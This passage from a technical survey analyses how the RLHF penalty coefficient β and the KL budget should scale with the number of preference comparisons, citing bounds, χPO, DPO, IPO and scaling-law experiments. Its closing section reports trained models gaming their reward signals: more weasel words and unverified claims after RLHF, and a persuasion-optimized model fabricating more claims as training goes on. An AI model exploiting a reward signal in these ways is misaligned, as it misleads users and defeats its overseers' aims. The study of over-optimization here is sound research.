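The symbol ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor", and s collects quantities such as the range of the rewards, the number of candidate policies and the required confidence. The middle term is the bias and the last is the over-optimization error. Lowering β reduces the bias and raises the over-optimization error. Their sum is smallest where its derivative, C − s/(β²n), is zero, which gives

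β = √( s/(Cn) )

A hundred times as many comparisons therefore justify a β one-tenth as large, and the shortfall also falls to one-tenth. The table compares three ways of setting β when the number of comparisons grows from 100 to 10,000, starting from the best β at 100. It uses s = 1 and C = 2.

| | β | Bias | Over-optimization error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 comparisons | 0.071 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.283 |
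| 10,000, β unchanged | 0.071 | 0.141 | 0.001 | 0.143 |
| 10,000, β falls as 1/√n | 0.0071 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.028 |
| 10,000, β falls as 1/n | 0.00071 | 0.001 | 0.141 | 0.143 |

Keeping β constant leaves the bias unchanged, while cutting β in proportion to 1/n keeps the over-optimization error from shrinking. Under either schedule, the bound levels off at about half its starting value, however many comparisons are added.

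The formula gives a rate of decline but is of little use for choosing β itself. The quantity s contains a factor of about 55 when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and about 485 million when they lie between 0 and 5. The best β also depends on C, and therefore on the policy one hopes to match. A developer who doesn't know C can set β to √(s/n), which keeps the 1/√n rate but makes the shortfall grow with C instead of √C. Huang and colleagues show that one value of β would work for all target policies, but they don't know how to find it from data.

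The rule also relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption that a single score explains people's choices. But preferences can be circular, with people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Huang and colleagues prove that good coverage of the target policy is then no longer enough. They show that for any method and any n, there is a problem on which the result falls short of the best by a fixed amount.

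### Why the KL penalty falls behind

For a policy that always gives the same answer, the table shows how the coverage coefficient and the KL divergence change as that answer becomes rarer under the reference model.

| Reference probability | Coverage coefficient C | Possible growth in reward error, √C | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 6.9 |
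| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 13.8 |

Each tenfold drop in a response's probability under the pretrained model multiplies the possible error by 3.2, until the error reaches the full range of the rewards, but adds only 2.3 nats to the KL divergence. A KL penalty grows more slowly than the possible error, whereas a chi-squared penalty grows faster and eventually overtakes it.

If rewards lie between 0 and R, training with the chi-squared penalty can multiply an answer's probability by at most about 1 + R/β, while training with the KL penalty can multiply it by up to exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 11 and 22,026.

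Huang and colleagues' algorithm, χPO, is DPO with the logarithm of π/π_ref replaced by the ratio plus its logarithm. The ratio corresponds to a chi-squared penalty and the logarithm to a KL penalty. The KL penalty is necessary because a chi-squared penalty alone can make an answer's probability exactly zero, which breaks the substitution that DPO relies on. The guarantee is the same however small the KL penalty's weight is, as long as it is positive, so the protection comes from the chi-squared penalty.

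### An example with four answers

To show that the difference matters, Huang and colleagues construct a case with one prompt and four possible answers. A common answer has reference probability 1/2 and true reward 1/2. Two rare answers each have reference probability 1/(2n); one has true reward 1 and the other 0. A poor answer with reward 0 has the remaining probability. The reward model can represent only two reward functions, the true one and one that swaps the rewards of the two rare answers.

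People compare n pairs of answers drawn from the reference model. The chance that neither rare answer appears in any pair is (1 − 1/n)^(2n), which is 12% at n = 10 and approaches 14% as n grows. When neither appears, both reward functions fit the data equally well, and the fitting procedure may return the wrong one.

Suppose the bad rare answer gets a fitted reward of 1, with n = 10 and β = 0.1. The optimum under a KL penalty weights each answer by π_ref exp(r̂/β). The common answer gets a weight of 0.5 × e⁵, or about 74, and the bad rare answer gets 0.05 × e¹⁰, or about 1,101. The other two together get 0.45. About 94% of the probability therefore goes to an answer that is worth nothing.

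| | True reward | Fitted reward | Reference model | KL penalty | χPO's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Good rare answer | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Bad rare answer | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Poor answer | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Average true reward | | | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

With the same β and the same mistaken reward, training with the KL penalty produces a policy far worse than the untrained reference model, while training with χPO's penalty still produces a small improvement. In the KL column, every answer that people saw also becomes less likely. Researchers have noticed the same effect in DPO, which can lower the probability of both preferred and rejected answers.

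Under the KL penalty, the bad rare answer becomes more likely than the common one when exp(1/(2β)) exceeds n, which means β is below 1/(2 log n). That threshold is 0.22 at n = 10, 0.072 at n = 1,000 and 0.036 at n = 1,000,000, so it falls much more slowly than 1/√n. If a developer set β to exactly 1/√n, β would be below the threshold from 75 comparisons onward. At 1,000 comparisons, the policy would give the bad answer 99.99% of the time.

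On this prompt alone, a somewhat larger β solves the problem. With β = 1/log n, the policy falls short of always giving the common answer by only about 1/√n. To rule out every β, Huang and colleagues add a second prompt, where the common answer is better than the rest by a small margin. If the margin and β are both 1/log n, the policy gives the better answer only 73% of the time. The resulting loss falls as 1/log n, so halving it requires squaring the number of comparisons, rather than quadrupling it as for a loss that falls as 1/√n.

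The reference model in the example changes with n, so that the rare answers stay just rare enough to be missing from a fair share of datasets. If it kept the probabilities it has at n = 10, each rare answer would appear about 100 times in 1,000 comparisons and the confusion would disappear. The example therefore shows a limit of the KL penalty that can arise at any sample size, but it doesn't show that developers should follow 1/(2 log n) as a schedule. Real language models always have answers too rare to appear in the data, but the harm depends on how the reward model extrapolates to them, and few reward models are limited to two extreme guesses.

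Huang and colleagues also compared χPO with DPO on summarising Reddit posts, using a model with one billion parameters and GPT-4o as the judge. At β = 0.05, a standard setting, χPO won 56.5% of comparisons with a baseline after one pass through the data and DPO won 55.8%, a difference within the margin of error. After four passes, χPO won 48.0% and DPO won 38.0%. At β = 0.005, χPO won 50.6% after one pass and 51.6% after four, while DPO won 14.7% and then 0.5%. The experiment therefore shows the effect of lowering β with n fixed. For a given β, χPO also stays much closer to the reference model, so some of its robustness may come from a stronger pull. The two methods were about equal when each used its best setting.

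### Putting the pessimism in the reward

Another approach keeps the KL penalty but gets its pessimism from the choice of reward function. In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) propose judging each policy by an adversarially chosen reward function that fits the comparisons reasonably well but scores that policy poorly. They then look for the policy with the best worst-case result. A coefficient η sets how much fit to the data can be given up to lower a policy's score.

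The guarantee holds when β, the weight on the KL penalty, is 1/√n and η is proportional to 1/√n. The shortfall in true reward relative to any policy that the data cover well then falls as 1/√n. The KL penalty adds β times that policy's divergence to the bound, so its contribution shrinks at the same rate as the other terms.

Searching over policies and adversarial rewards together is impractical for a language model, but the problem simplifies if one can choose the reward first and the policy second. The best policy for each reward is then still π_ref exp(r/β)/Z. Substituting this formula reduces the procedure to minimising the DPO loss plus ηβ times an ordinary supervised loss, which trains the model to imitate a baseline set of answers. Liu and colleagues use the preferred answers in the dataset as this baseline. The supervised term works as an adversarial regulariser, and its weight, ηβ,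 falls as 1/n. An ordinary Bayesian prior fades at the same rate, because the DPO loss is an average over comparisons. In the same procedure, therefore, the KL coefficient should fall as 1/√n and the weight on imitation as 1/n.

Huang and colleagues object to the step that reverses the order. The step is valid if the set of possible reward functions is convex (any weighted average of two members is also in the set) or meets a similar condition, but reward functions represented by neural networks need not meet either condition. In the four-answer example, a learner that chooses its policy first can hedge against both reward functions by giving the common answer, but one that must choose a reward function first can't. The supervised loss on the reference model's answers doesn't help it choose, because the two reward functions are mirror images. With the second prompt included, the combined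 loss fails for every β and every weight on the supervised term.

The counterexample refutes the general guarantee for the practical method, but the method may still be useful. The counterexample has only two reward functions, and a large network can represent many intermediate ones. When Liu and colleagues added the supervised loss to the training of two chat models with about seven billion parameters, both did better than their DPO versions.

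### Faster learning when the penalised optimum is the goal

The guarantees so far concern true reward alone. If the goal is instead the penalised optimum at a fixed β, the shortfall is β times the policy's KL divergence from that optimum. For small reward errors, this is roughly proportional to the square of the error. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, their true reward gap is 0.85 and β is 1. Overestimating the gap by 0.1 gives a shortfall of about 0.001, and overestimating it by 0.01 gives about 0.00001. Since reward errors shrink as 1/√n, the shortfall shrinks as 1/n.

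Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, proved that for a small shortfall δ, their method needs a number of samples proportional to 1/δ, where earlier analyses had given 1/δ². Their result assumes that the reference model covers all answers well. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) relaxes this assumption by using pessimism, so that the data need to cover only the optimal policy. For a family of penalties that includes chi-squared but excludes KL, the 1/δ rate requires neither pessimism nor coverage of the optimal policy.

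Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, determined the best achievable worst-case shortfall, up to logarithmic factors, for a finite list of S prompts with A answers each. Their learner sees noisy rewards for n answers drawn from the reference model. If C here is the largest factor by which the optimum raises any answer's probability, the shortfall is about SAC/(βn) when β is above √(SAC/n), and about √(SAC/n) when β is below it. When SAC is 8, the faster 1/n rate begins at around 800 samples for β = 0.1 and around 3,200 for β = 0.05, and nothing in the result requires a smaller β.

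The result also helps a developer who cares only about true reward. The loss in true reward against a target policy is at most the shortfall above plus β times the target's KL divergence from the reference model. If C stays bounded as β falls, the β that best balances SAC/(βn) against a bias proportional to β again falls as 1/√n. A KL penalty can therefore follow the 1/√n rule if something else supplies the pessimism. The algorithm that Ji and colleagues analyse does this by subtracting a margin from each answer's average reward. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times the answer appears. In the four-answer example, this would give the unseen answers the lowest scores. Language models would need a substitute for the counts.

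Without pessimism, lowering β weakens the guarantee much more. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) establishes the fast rate for a learner that acts on its fitted rewards without adjusting them. The proof relies on a limit, at a fixed β, on the factor by which any candidate optimum can raise an answer's probability. That limit is exponential in 1/β, and Ji and colleagues note that the guarantee worsens in the same way. For the guarantee to stay useful, β can fall no faster than about 1/log n.

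Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, shows that the danger is real even without an unlucky choice between two reward functions. In his example, the reference model takes a main action half the time, and that action succeeds three times out of four. The model spreads the other half of its probability over a very large number of rare actions, each of which succeeds half the time. The data contain about one trial of each rare action, so many of them show only successes. Once β is below the order of H/log n, where H is roughly the number of steps over which rewards count, a policy based on the raw averages puts at least half of its probability on these lucky actions. Its expected loss stays a constant fraction of the attainable reward, while the loss of a pessimistic version tends to zero.

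Here too, the number of rare actions grows with the data, so the example describes a worst case at each sample size. Pessimism doesn't always help. In Liu's simulation of a different problem with a large β, the policy without pessimism lost less than either pessimistic one. He leaves open whether large values of β ever require pessimism.

### When each pair has a single label

DPO has another problem with scarce data that no choice of β removes. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, trace it to how DPO converts preferences into rewards. If answer A wins a share p of its comparisons with B, DPO's target for the difference in their log-ratios is log(p/(1 − p))/β, which is the 0.85/β given earlier when p = 0.7. But if people compared the pair only once, the winner's observed share is 1 and the target is infinite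 for any β. The loss then keeps falling as the loser's probability approaches zero, and the pull toward the reference model no longer stops training from pushing that probability down.

Liu, Lu and colleagues illustrate this with three answers and a single comparison, in which the first answer beats the second. Any policy that never gives the second answer minimises the DPO loss. One such policy splits its probability evenly between the first answer and the third, which is the worst of the three. Adding the supervised loss on the preferred answer puts all the probability on the first answer.

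The effect of more feedback therefore depends on which pairs are labelled. If a developer collects 10,000 more labels, each for a new pair, every pair still has a one-sided record and an infinite target. If the extra labels go to pairs that people have already compared, the records become mixed. When 70% of people prefer A, three labels all agree 37% of the time, and ten labels all agree 3% of the time. Repeated labelling strengthens the pull because it lowers the target from infinity toward 0.85/β.

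Azar and colleagues propose an alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), which uses the win rate itself in place of its log-odds. For a win rate p, its target for the difference in log-ratios is (p − 0.5)/β, which is 0.5/β after a single label and 0.2/β when p is 70%. At β = 0.1, a single label multiplies the winner's odds by at most 148. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) describes IPO as a remedy for overfitting in methods based on the Bradley-Terry formula. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) cites a small synthetic experiment in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO avoided it.

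In practice, DPO training stops long before any probability reaches zero, and β affects how far the probabilities move. The weight that DPO gives to a pair in each training step is β/(1 + exp(βh)), where h is the current difference in log-ratios. This weight falls to 1% of β when h reaches 4.6 at β = 1, but only when h reaches 92 at β = 0.05. Until then, each further pass through the same labels keeps increasing h. This may partly explain why DPO's win rate at β = 0.05 in the summarisation experiment fell with each further pass.

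## How does the useful distance from the starting model grow with the number of comparisons?

Worst-case bounds give little idea of how far an actual policy can move before its answers get worse. Researchers have measured that distance since 2022, and in 2026 they began to work out how it depends on the number of comparisons, n. The best current estimate is that the useful KL budget, K, grows in proportion to log n. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million would then raise the budget from about 9 nats to about 14 and lower β by only 18%.

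### The true reward rises and then falls

Finding the distance at which training starts to do harm requires measuring the true reward at many distances, and asking people every time is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score counts as the true reward by definition. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then used most of these labels to train proxies, smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters that stand in for the one a developer would fit to human comparisons.

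They then optimised against a proxy using reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty, and using best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Best-of-N involves no training, but the answers it keeps follow a new distribution. Its KL divergence from the starting model is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 5.9 nats for N = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for N = 60,000.

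With both methods the gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves to the gain in gold score:

best-of-N: gain = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, a measures how fast the true reward rises at first, and b measures how strongly over-optimization then lowers it. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the curve up to 10 nats.

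Setting the slope to zero puts the best-of-N peak at d = a/(2b), a budget of a²/(4b²) nats, where the gain is a²/(4b). The reinforcement learning peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1). A quarter of the best budget already gives 75% of the best gain with best-of-N and 85% with reinforcement learning. The gain falls to zero at four times the best budget with best-of-N and at about 7.4 times with reinforcement learning. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies should therefore stop early.

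If a/b rises with n, the peak moves outward and the pull can weaken. Gao and colleagues tested this by varying n. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies predicted the gold model's choices barely better than guessing, and optimising against them achieved very little. Above that threshold, more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. The comparisons had to be new ones. Guessing gives a validation loss of 0.693, and training once on 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686. Training four times on the same 2,000 lowered the loss only to 0.684, while using 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Larger proxies improved faster above the threshold but needed nearly as many comparisons to reach it.

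Both a and b changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. The researchers found no pattern as clean for n, so their results show which way the peak moves but don't give a formula for it. They found weak evidence that proxies with the same validation loss are equally robust, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data. If that holds up, validation loss would be a better guide to the budget than n.

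Gao and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning with various KL penalties. The gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved. A larger penalty coefficient, β, made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much as stopping sooner would have. They warn that this result may depend on training settings. If it holds generally, the gold score depends on the divergence at which training ends, and β and the number of training steps are two ways to control that divergence. A developer who keeps a small β but trains for longer may therefore go past the peak in the gold score.

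However, a divergence limit in nats does not carry over from one method to another. Reinforcement learning diverged far more than best-of-N, both in improving the gold score and in over-optimizing. A policy can change in many ways that affect neither the proxy's score nor the true reward, and all of them add to the divergence.

Methods without a separate reward model show the same rise and fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and the related method SLiC, each at seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. As divergence increased, win rates rose and then fell, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted them well. The smallest model began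 to over-optimize almost at once. IPO was less prone to over-optimization than the other two methods, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no sign of it.

In the same experiments, runs with a weak pull did best after only a quarter of the dataset and then declined. During a pass of DPO through the data, each additional batch of comparisons also moves the policy further from the reference model, so the decline may come from the greater distance and doesn't show that the later comparisons were harmful. Separating the two effects requires comparing policies trained on datasets of different sizes at the same distance from the reference model.

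### Why random error alone gives no peak

Gao and colleagues proved that the simplest kind of random error in a proxy cannot produce a peak. So if fitting the proxy to few comparisons adds only that kind of error, it does not explain the fall.

Suppose the proxy's score is the true reward X plus an independent error Z, and that both are normally distributed with mean zero. Among answers with a proxy score of c, the average true reward is

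E[X | X + Z = c] = c · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

This is a straight line that always slopes upward. If the true reward and the error have equal variance, the true reward is on average half the proxy score. In units of the true reward's standard deviation, the best of 1,000 answers by proxy score then has an average proxy score of 4.6 and an average true reward of 2.3. For the best of a million, these averages are 6.9 and 3.4. The true gain is smaller than the proxy gain, but choosing from more answers still yields better ones. Even when the error has four times the variance of the true reward, the best of 1,000 has an average true reward of 1.4.

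More comparisons would shrink Var(Z) and make the line steeper. With error of this kind, the line has no peak, so the best budget is unlimited for every n.

The observed falls must therefore come from errors that are not independent of the true reward, or not normally distributed. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show that normally distributed errors can cause a fall if they are larger for some answers than for others. An extreme proxy score is then most likely to belong to the kind of answer with the largest errors. If those are the bad answers, picking the highest-scoring of enough candidates does worse than picking one at random. In their simulations, this could happen with a proxy rank accuracy as high as 0.83. Errors with heavy tails can also cause a fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in their curves to answers unlike those in the training data.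 For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better, which was true of its training answers but stops being true when answers get very long.

How quickly the peak moves with n therefore depends on how quickly these kinds of errors shrink, and there is no general theory of that. It is easier to find the most that n comparisons could achieve, whatever the proxy's errors look like.

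### The most that n comparisons can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask directly how the budget should depend on the amount of data. They treat training as a selection problem. There is a large collection of possible answers, each with its own true reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes some of these answers suitable, each with probability p. People have compared n pairs of answers, and nobody chose the pairs with any knowledge of the rewards. The starting model picks among suitable answers without regard to reward, so its average reward is μ. A trained policy may use the comparisons in any way it likes, as long as its average divergence from the starting model is at most K. Its gain, the amount by which its average reward exceeds μ, then satisfies

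gain ≤ σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pn) } )

The smaller of K and log(1 + 2pn) sets the limit. If K is smaller, the policy cannot move far enough to use all the information in the comparisons. If log(1 + 2pn) is smaller, the comparisons contain too little information to make moving further worthwhile.

The proof treats the two limits separately. The limit from K arises because answers with very high rewards are rare under the starting model. For any β, the exact solution derived in the first section implies that average reward minus β times the divergence is at most β log Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the starting model. For a normally distributed reward, β log Z equals μ + σ²/(2β). A policy with a divergence of at most K therefore satisfies

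gain ≤ βK + σ²/(2β)

This holds for every positive β. The right-hand side is smallest at β = σ/√(2K), which gives a bound of σ√(2K). Mroueh (2024) had derived the same bound in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* for rewards whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. The bound also explains why the true reward in earlier experiments rose at first roughly as the square root of the divergence.

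The limit from n arises because the policy knows nothing about answers that no one compared. The n comparisons involve at most 2n answers, and on average at most 2pn of these suit a given prompt. Every other answer still has an expected reward of μ. No policy can therefore beat one that always picks the best suitable answer among those compared. Let G be the amount by which that answer's reward exceeds μ, or zero if none does. For any positive t, exp(tG) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t(R − μ)) over the suitable compared answers, where R is each answer's reward. Each term of the sum averages exp(t²σ²/2), so

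E[exp(tG)] ≤ 1 + 2pn exp(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pn) exp(t²σ²/2)

Because the exponential function curves upward, exp(t E[G]) is at most E[exp(tG)]. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[G] ≤ log(1 + 2pn)/t + tσ²/2

This is the earlier inequality with log(1 + 2pn) in place of K and 1/t in place of β, so the smallest value of the bound, the ceiling, is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pn)). Adding one nat to the budget raises the ceiling as much as multiplying the number of comparisons by about e. With p = 1, the ceiling is 4.5σ for 10,000 comparisons and 5.4σ for a million.

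A policy can come close to the ceiling. Aouad and colleagues show that comparing every pair in a set of about √(2n) answers takes n comparisons and reveals their complete order. The policy then draws about exp(K) suitable answers at random from the set and returns the best. When K and p√n are both large, its gain is about σ√(2 min{K, log(p√(2n))}). Because log √n is half of log n, this gain falls short of the ceiling by a factor of at most about √2 when n is large. The same holds when labels are noisy and follow the Bradley-Terry formula, because each answer takes part in so many comparisons that its share of wins ranks it almost correctly.

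Aouad and colleagues conclude that the budget K should grow in proportion to log(pn). They argue that a slower increase leaves gains unused and a faster one risks over-optimization. The theorem supports only the claim about slower growth. In the construction that nearly reaches the ceiling, the proxy scores each answer at its expected true reward given the comparisons. This proxy does not overestimate the true reward on average, so a budget far above log(pn) adds nothing but does no harm, whereas with an ordinary proxy the gain would fall. The theorem therefore shows where more budget stops helping, but with a real reward model over-optimization may begin at a smaller budget.

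### Testing the prediction

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, sampled 600 answers to each from a 4-billion-parameter model, and paired them into 300 comparisons per prompt. They then trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. To test a proxy, they generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-N for many values of N, and recorded the highest average gold score that any N achieved. They repeated the test with policies of the form π_ref exp(r/β)/Z, which they approximated by reweighting the same answers.

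They fitted four curves to the results, each with two free constants. The table shows R², the share of the variation in peak gain that each curve accounts for.

| Proxy parameters | Labels | Optimisation | √(log n) | log n | √n | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
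| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Exact | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

In the noisy runs, 33.6% of the labels differed from the gold model's preference, and the fit was only slightly looser. The data clearly rule out growth as fast as √n, but they separate √(log n) from log n much less well. With exact labels, the tests favoured √(log n) for the two larger proxies, but the two curves were statistically indistinguishable for the smallest. With noisy labels, log n fitted marginally better. The curves are hard to separate because log n only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, from 6.4 to 12.6, and over that range √(log n) is nearly a linear function of log n.

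Since the gain grows at most as the square root of the budget K, the budget needs to grow as log n if the peak gain is proportional to √(log n), and as (log n)² if the peak gain is proportional to log n. Between 10,000 and a million comparisons, the budget would grow by a factor of 1.5 in the first case and 2.25 in the second.

The experiment measured the peak's height but did not test the formula for its location. The largest N, 8,192, corresponds to a divergence of 8.0 nats, and reweighting 8,192 answers cannot produce one above 9.0. With p = 1, the rule K = log(pn) gives a budget of about 8 nats at 3,000 comparisons and 12.6 at 300,000. So for most of the datasets, the prescribed budget was beyond the experiment's range unless p is well below 1, and the paper gives no estimate of p.

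The experiment also differs from the theory because no answer appeared in more than one pair. In the selection model, such pairs show only which of two answers is better. The winner is on average 0.56σ above the mean, so the achievable gain would stay at 0.56σ however many pairs people added. The test answers were also new, and in the selection model the comparisons provide no information about new answers. The proxies in the experiment improved because they learned what good answers have in common. The √(log n) curve is therefore better supported as an observed regularity than as a consequence of the theorem.

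It is also unclear how far the regularity extends. Aouad and colleagues increased n by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so they measured the benefit of covering more prompts rather than of comparing more answers to the same ones. They used labels from a model and did not train a policy. Gao and colleagues found that policy training uses up divergence much faster than best-of-N. Aouad and colleagues say the next things to test are human preferences and policy training.

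The theorem doesn't cover feedback collected in rounds, because people then compare answers from a policy that earlier comparisons have shaped. Gao and colleagues made a rough calculation for this case, assuming that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up. After k equal rounds of reinforcement learning, the gain is d(a − b log d + b log k), which peaks at d = k exp(a/b − 1). The useful distance is then proportional to the number of rounds, and the budget in nats is proportional to the square of that number, which grows far faster than log n. They expect this to hold only up to some maximum number of rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports an experiment with four rounds, in which the improvement tailed off after the third for most methods.

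### From a budget to a coefficient

Most developers set β rather than K. The proof above already contains the conversion for normally distributed rewards. Training to the optimum at a given β raises the average reward by σ²/β and produces a divergence of σ²/(2β²), so a budget of K corresponds to

β = σ / √(2K)

The table applies this to the rule K = log(pn).

| Comparisons | K at p = 1 (nats) | β at p = 1 | K at p = 0.001 (nats) | β at p = 0.001 |
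|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.23σ | 2.3 | 0.47σ |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 0.21σ | 4.6 | 0.33σ |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.19σ | 6.9 | 0.27σ |

Increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to one million lowers β by 18% when p = 1. When p = 0.001, the same increase lowers β by 42%, because only about ten of the original 10,000 comparisons were relevant to any one prompt, so the initial budget was small. If the budget instead grows as the square of log n, which the experiment does not rule out, β falls by a third when p = 1.

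All of these are small compared with the 90% fall in β that would follow from the 1/√n rule for a reward model with only estimation error. For normally distributed rewards, the budget would then grow a hundredfold, from 9.2 nats to about 920. The two results differ so much because the 1/√n rule assumes that every comparison makes the scores of unseen answers more accurate, while the selection model assumes that a comparison is informative only about the two answers in it. Real reward models generalise to new answers, but imperfectly, so neither assumption describes them.

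The σ in the conversion must be the standard deviation of the proxy's rewards over the reference model's answers, because training uses those rewards. If σ grows by more than 22% between 10,000 and a million comparisons, a developer who follows the logarithmic rule with p = 1 and does not rescale the rewards has to raise β.

Real rewards are also not exactly normally distributed. On four test prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the gold scores had a longer tail on the side of bad answers. If a proxy's rewards have that shape, a given β produces less divergence than the formula predicts, so reaching the same budget takes a somewhat smaller β.

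### What happens when developers lower β

Direct tests of the coefficient β have varied the quality of the reward model by changing its size, not the number of comparisons. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train a 13-billion-parameter chat model with two reward models, which had 13 billion and 70 billion parameters and had learned from the same set of about 61,000 comparisons. They tried values of β between 0.01 and 0.05. With the smaller reward model, average performance across all their tests dropped sharply as β decreased. The larger one was more robust and did best at a smaller β, so they used 0.0325 with it and 0.05 with the smaller one.

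This fits the idea that a more accurate reward model can support a greater distance. But Ivison and colleagues did not normalise the rewards, and they note that reward models can have very different output ranges. If the larger reward model's scores were less spread out, part of the 35% reduction in β only kept the pull at the same strength relative to the rewards.

They also trained the reward models on a larger mixture of datasets. For the 13-billion-parameter reward model, this raised the score on a standard test of reward models from 61.0 to 79.8 and improved the results of choosing the best of 16 answers. But after reinforcement learning, the policy's average score was 61.6, compared with 62.2 using the original data. The coefficient β was 0.05 in both cases, so the experiment doesn't show whether the better reward model would have produced a better policy at a smaller β. The mixture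 also contained different kinds of comparisons, so the experiment is a poor test of the effect of quantity alone.

The best β depended on the measure. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell at low β, while the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which GPT-4 judges the answers, was highest at the lowest β plotted. Ivison and colleagues explain that the reward models had learned from GPT-4's preferences, so following those models more closely raised the win rate.

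The same difficulty affects a recent experiment in which a very weak pull scored best. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained models to write stories using a form of DPO in which a proxy judge continually compares new pairs of the policy's own answers. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge rated the results. Of five values of β from 0.1 to 0.002, the smallest gave the highest gold rating, peaking at more than 1,100 Elo points (a scale derived from wins and losses), against about 380 at β = 0.1. Only smoothed records of the divergence survived, and the researchers did not derive a safe limit from them. The proxies had learned from the gold judge's labels and belonged to the same model family. In another run in the study, where β was 0.02 by default, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated checkpoint began with the same line.

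## Does more feedback remove the errors that the pull protects against?

More comparisons remove only some of a reward model's errors. If raters tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, a reward model fitted to a million of their comparisons will reproduce that preference more faithfully than one fitted to a thousand. The pull toward the reference model limits the harm from this error as well as from errors due to scarce data. The pull can weaken as more data reduces the latter, but it must stay strong enough to limit the harm from the errors that remain.

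The schedules for β and K in the last two sections don't account for most of these remaining errors. The 1/√n rule assumes that raters are right on average. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues, a gold model both labelled the comparisons and defined the true reward, so a bias in the labels could not count as an error, as it can when people supply them.

### Errors that stay

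Systematic error is the part of a reward model's error that remains no matter how many comparisons of the same kind people make. One source is bias that raters share, such as a preference for long answers or for answers that agree with them. Using several raters per pair doesn't necessarily help. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may err in the same direction, and so agree with each other and pass the usual quality checks.

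Raters also misjudge things they cannot check. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80% of its answers got the top rating for satisfaction, a 48% increase. On a test of political neutrality, weasel words increased by 9.8%, empty rhetoric by 6.1% and unverified claims by 4.2%.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes a model rewarded only for how far it shifted a listener's beliefs. In a test based on Old Bailey trials with stubborn listeners, the model fabricated about one claim per game at the start of training and more than six after 100 steps. The experiment did not vary the amount of feedback, but measuring more belief shifts would hardly have reduced the fabrication, because fabrication did shift beliefs.

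A third source is poor coverage, which further comparisons of the old answers do little to improve.

Ordinary testing can miss these errors. Developers usually hold back some comparisons and check how well the reward model predicts them. The held-back comparisons contain the same biases and the same kinds of answers as the rest, so accuracy goes up as the reward model learns those biases.

### A budget that levels off

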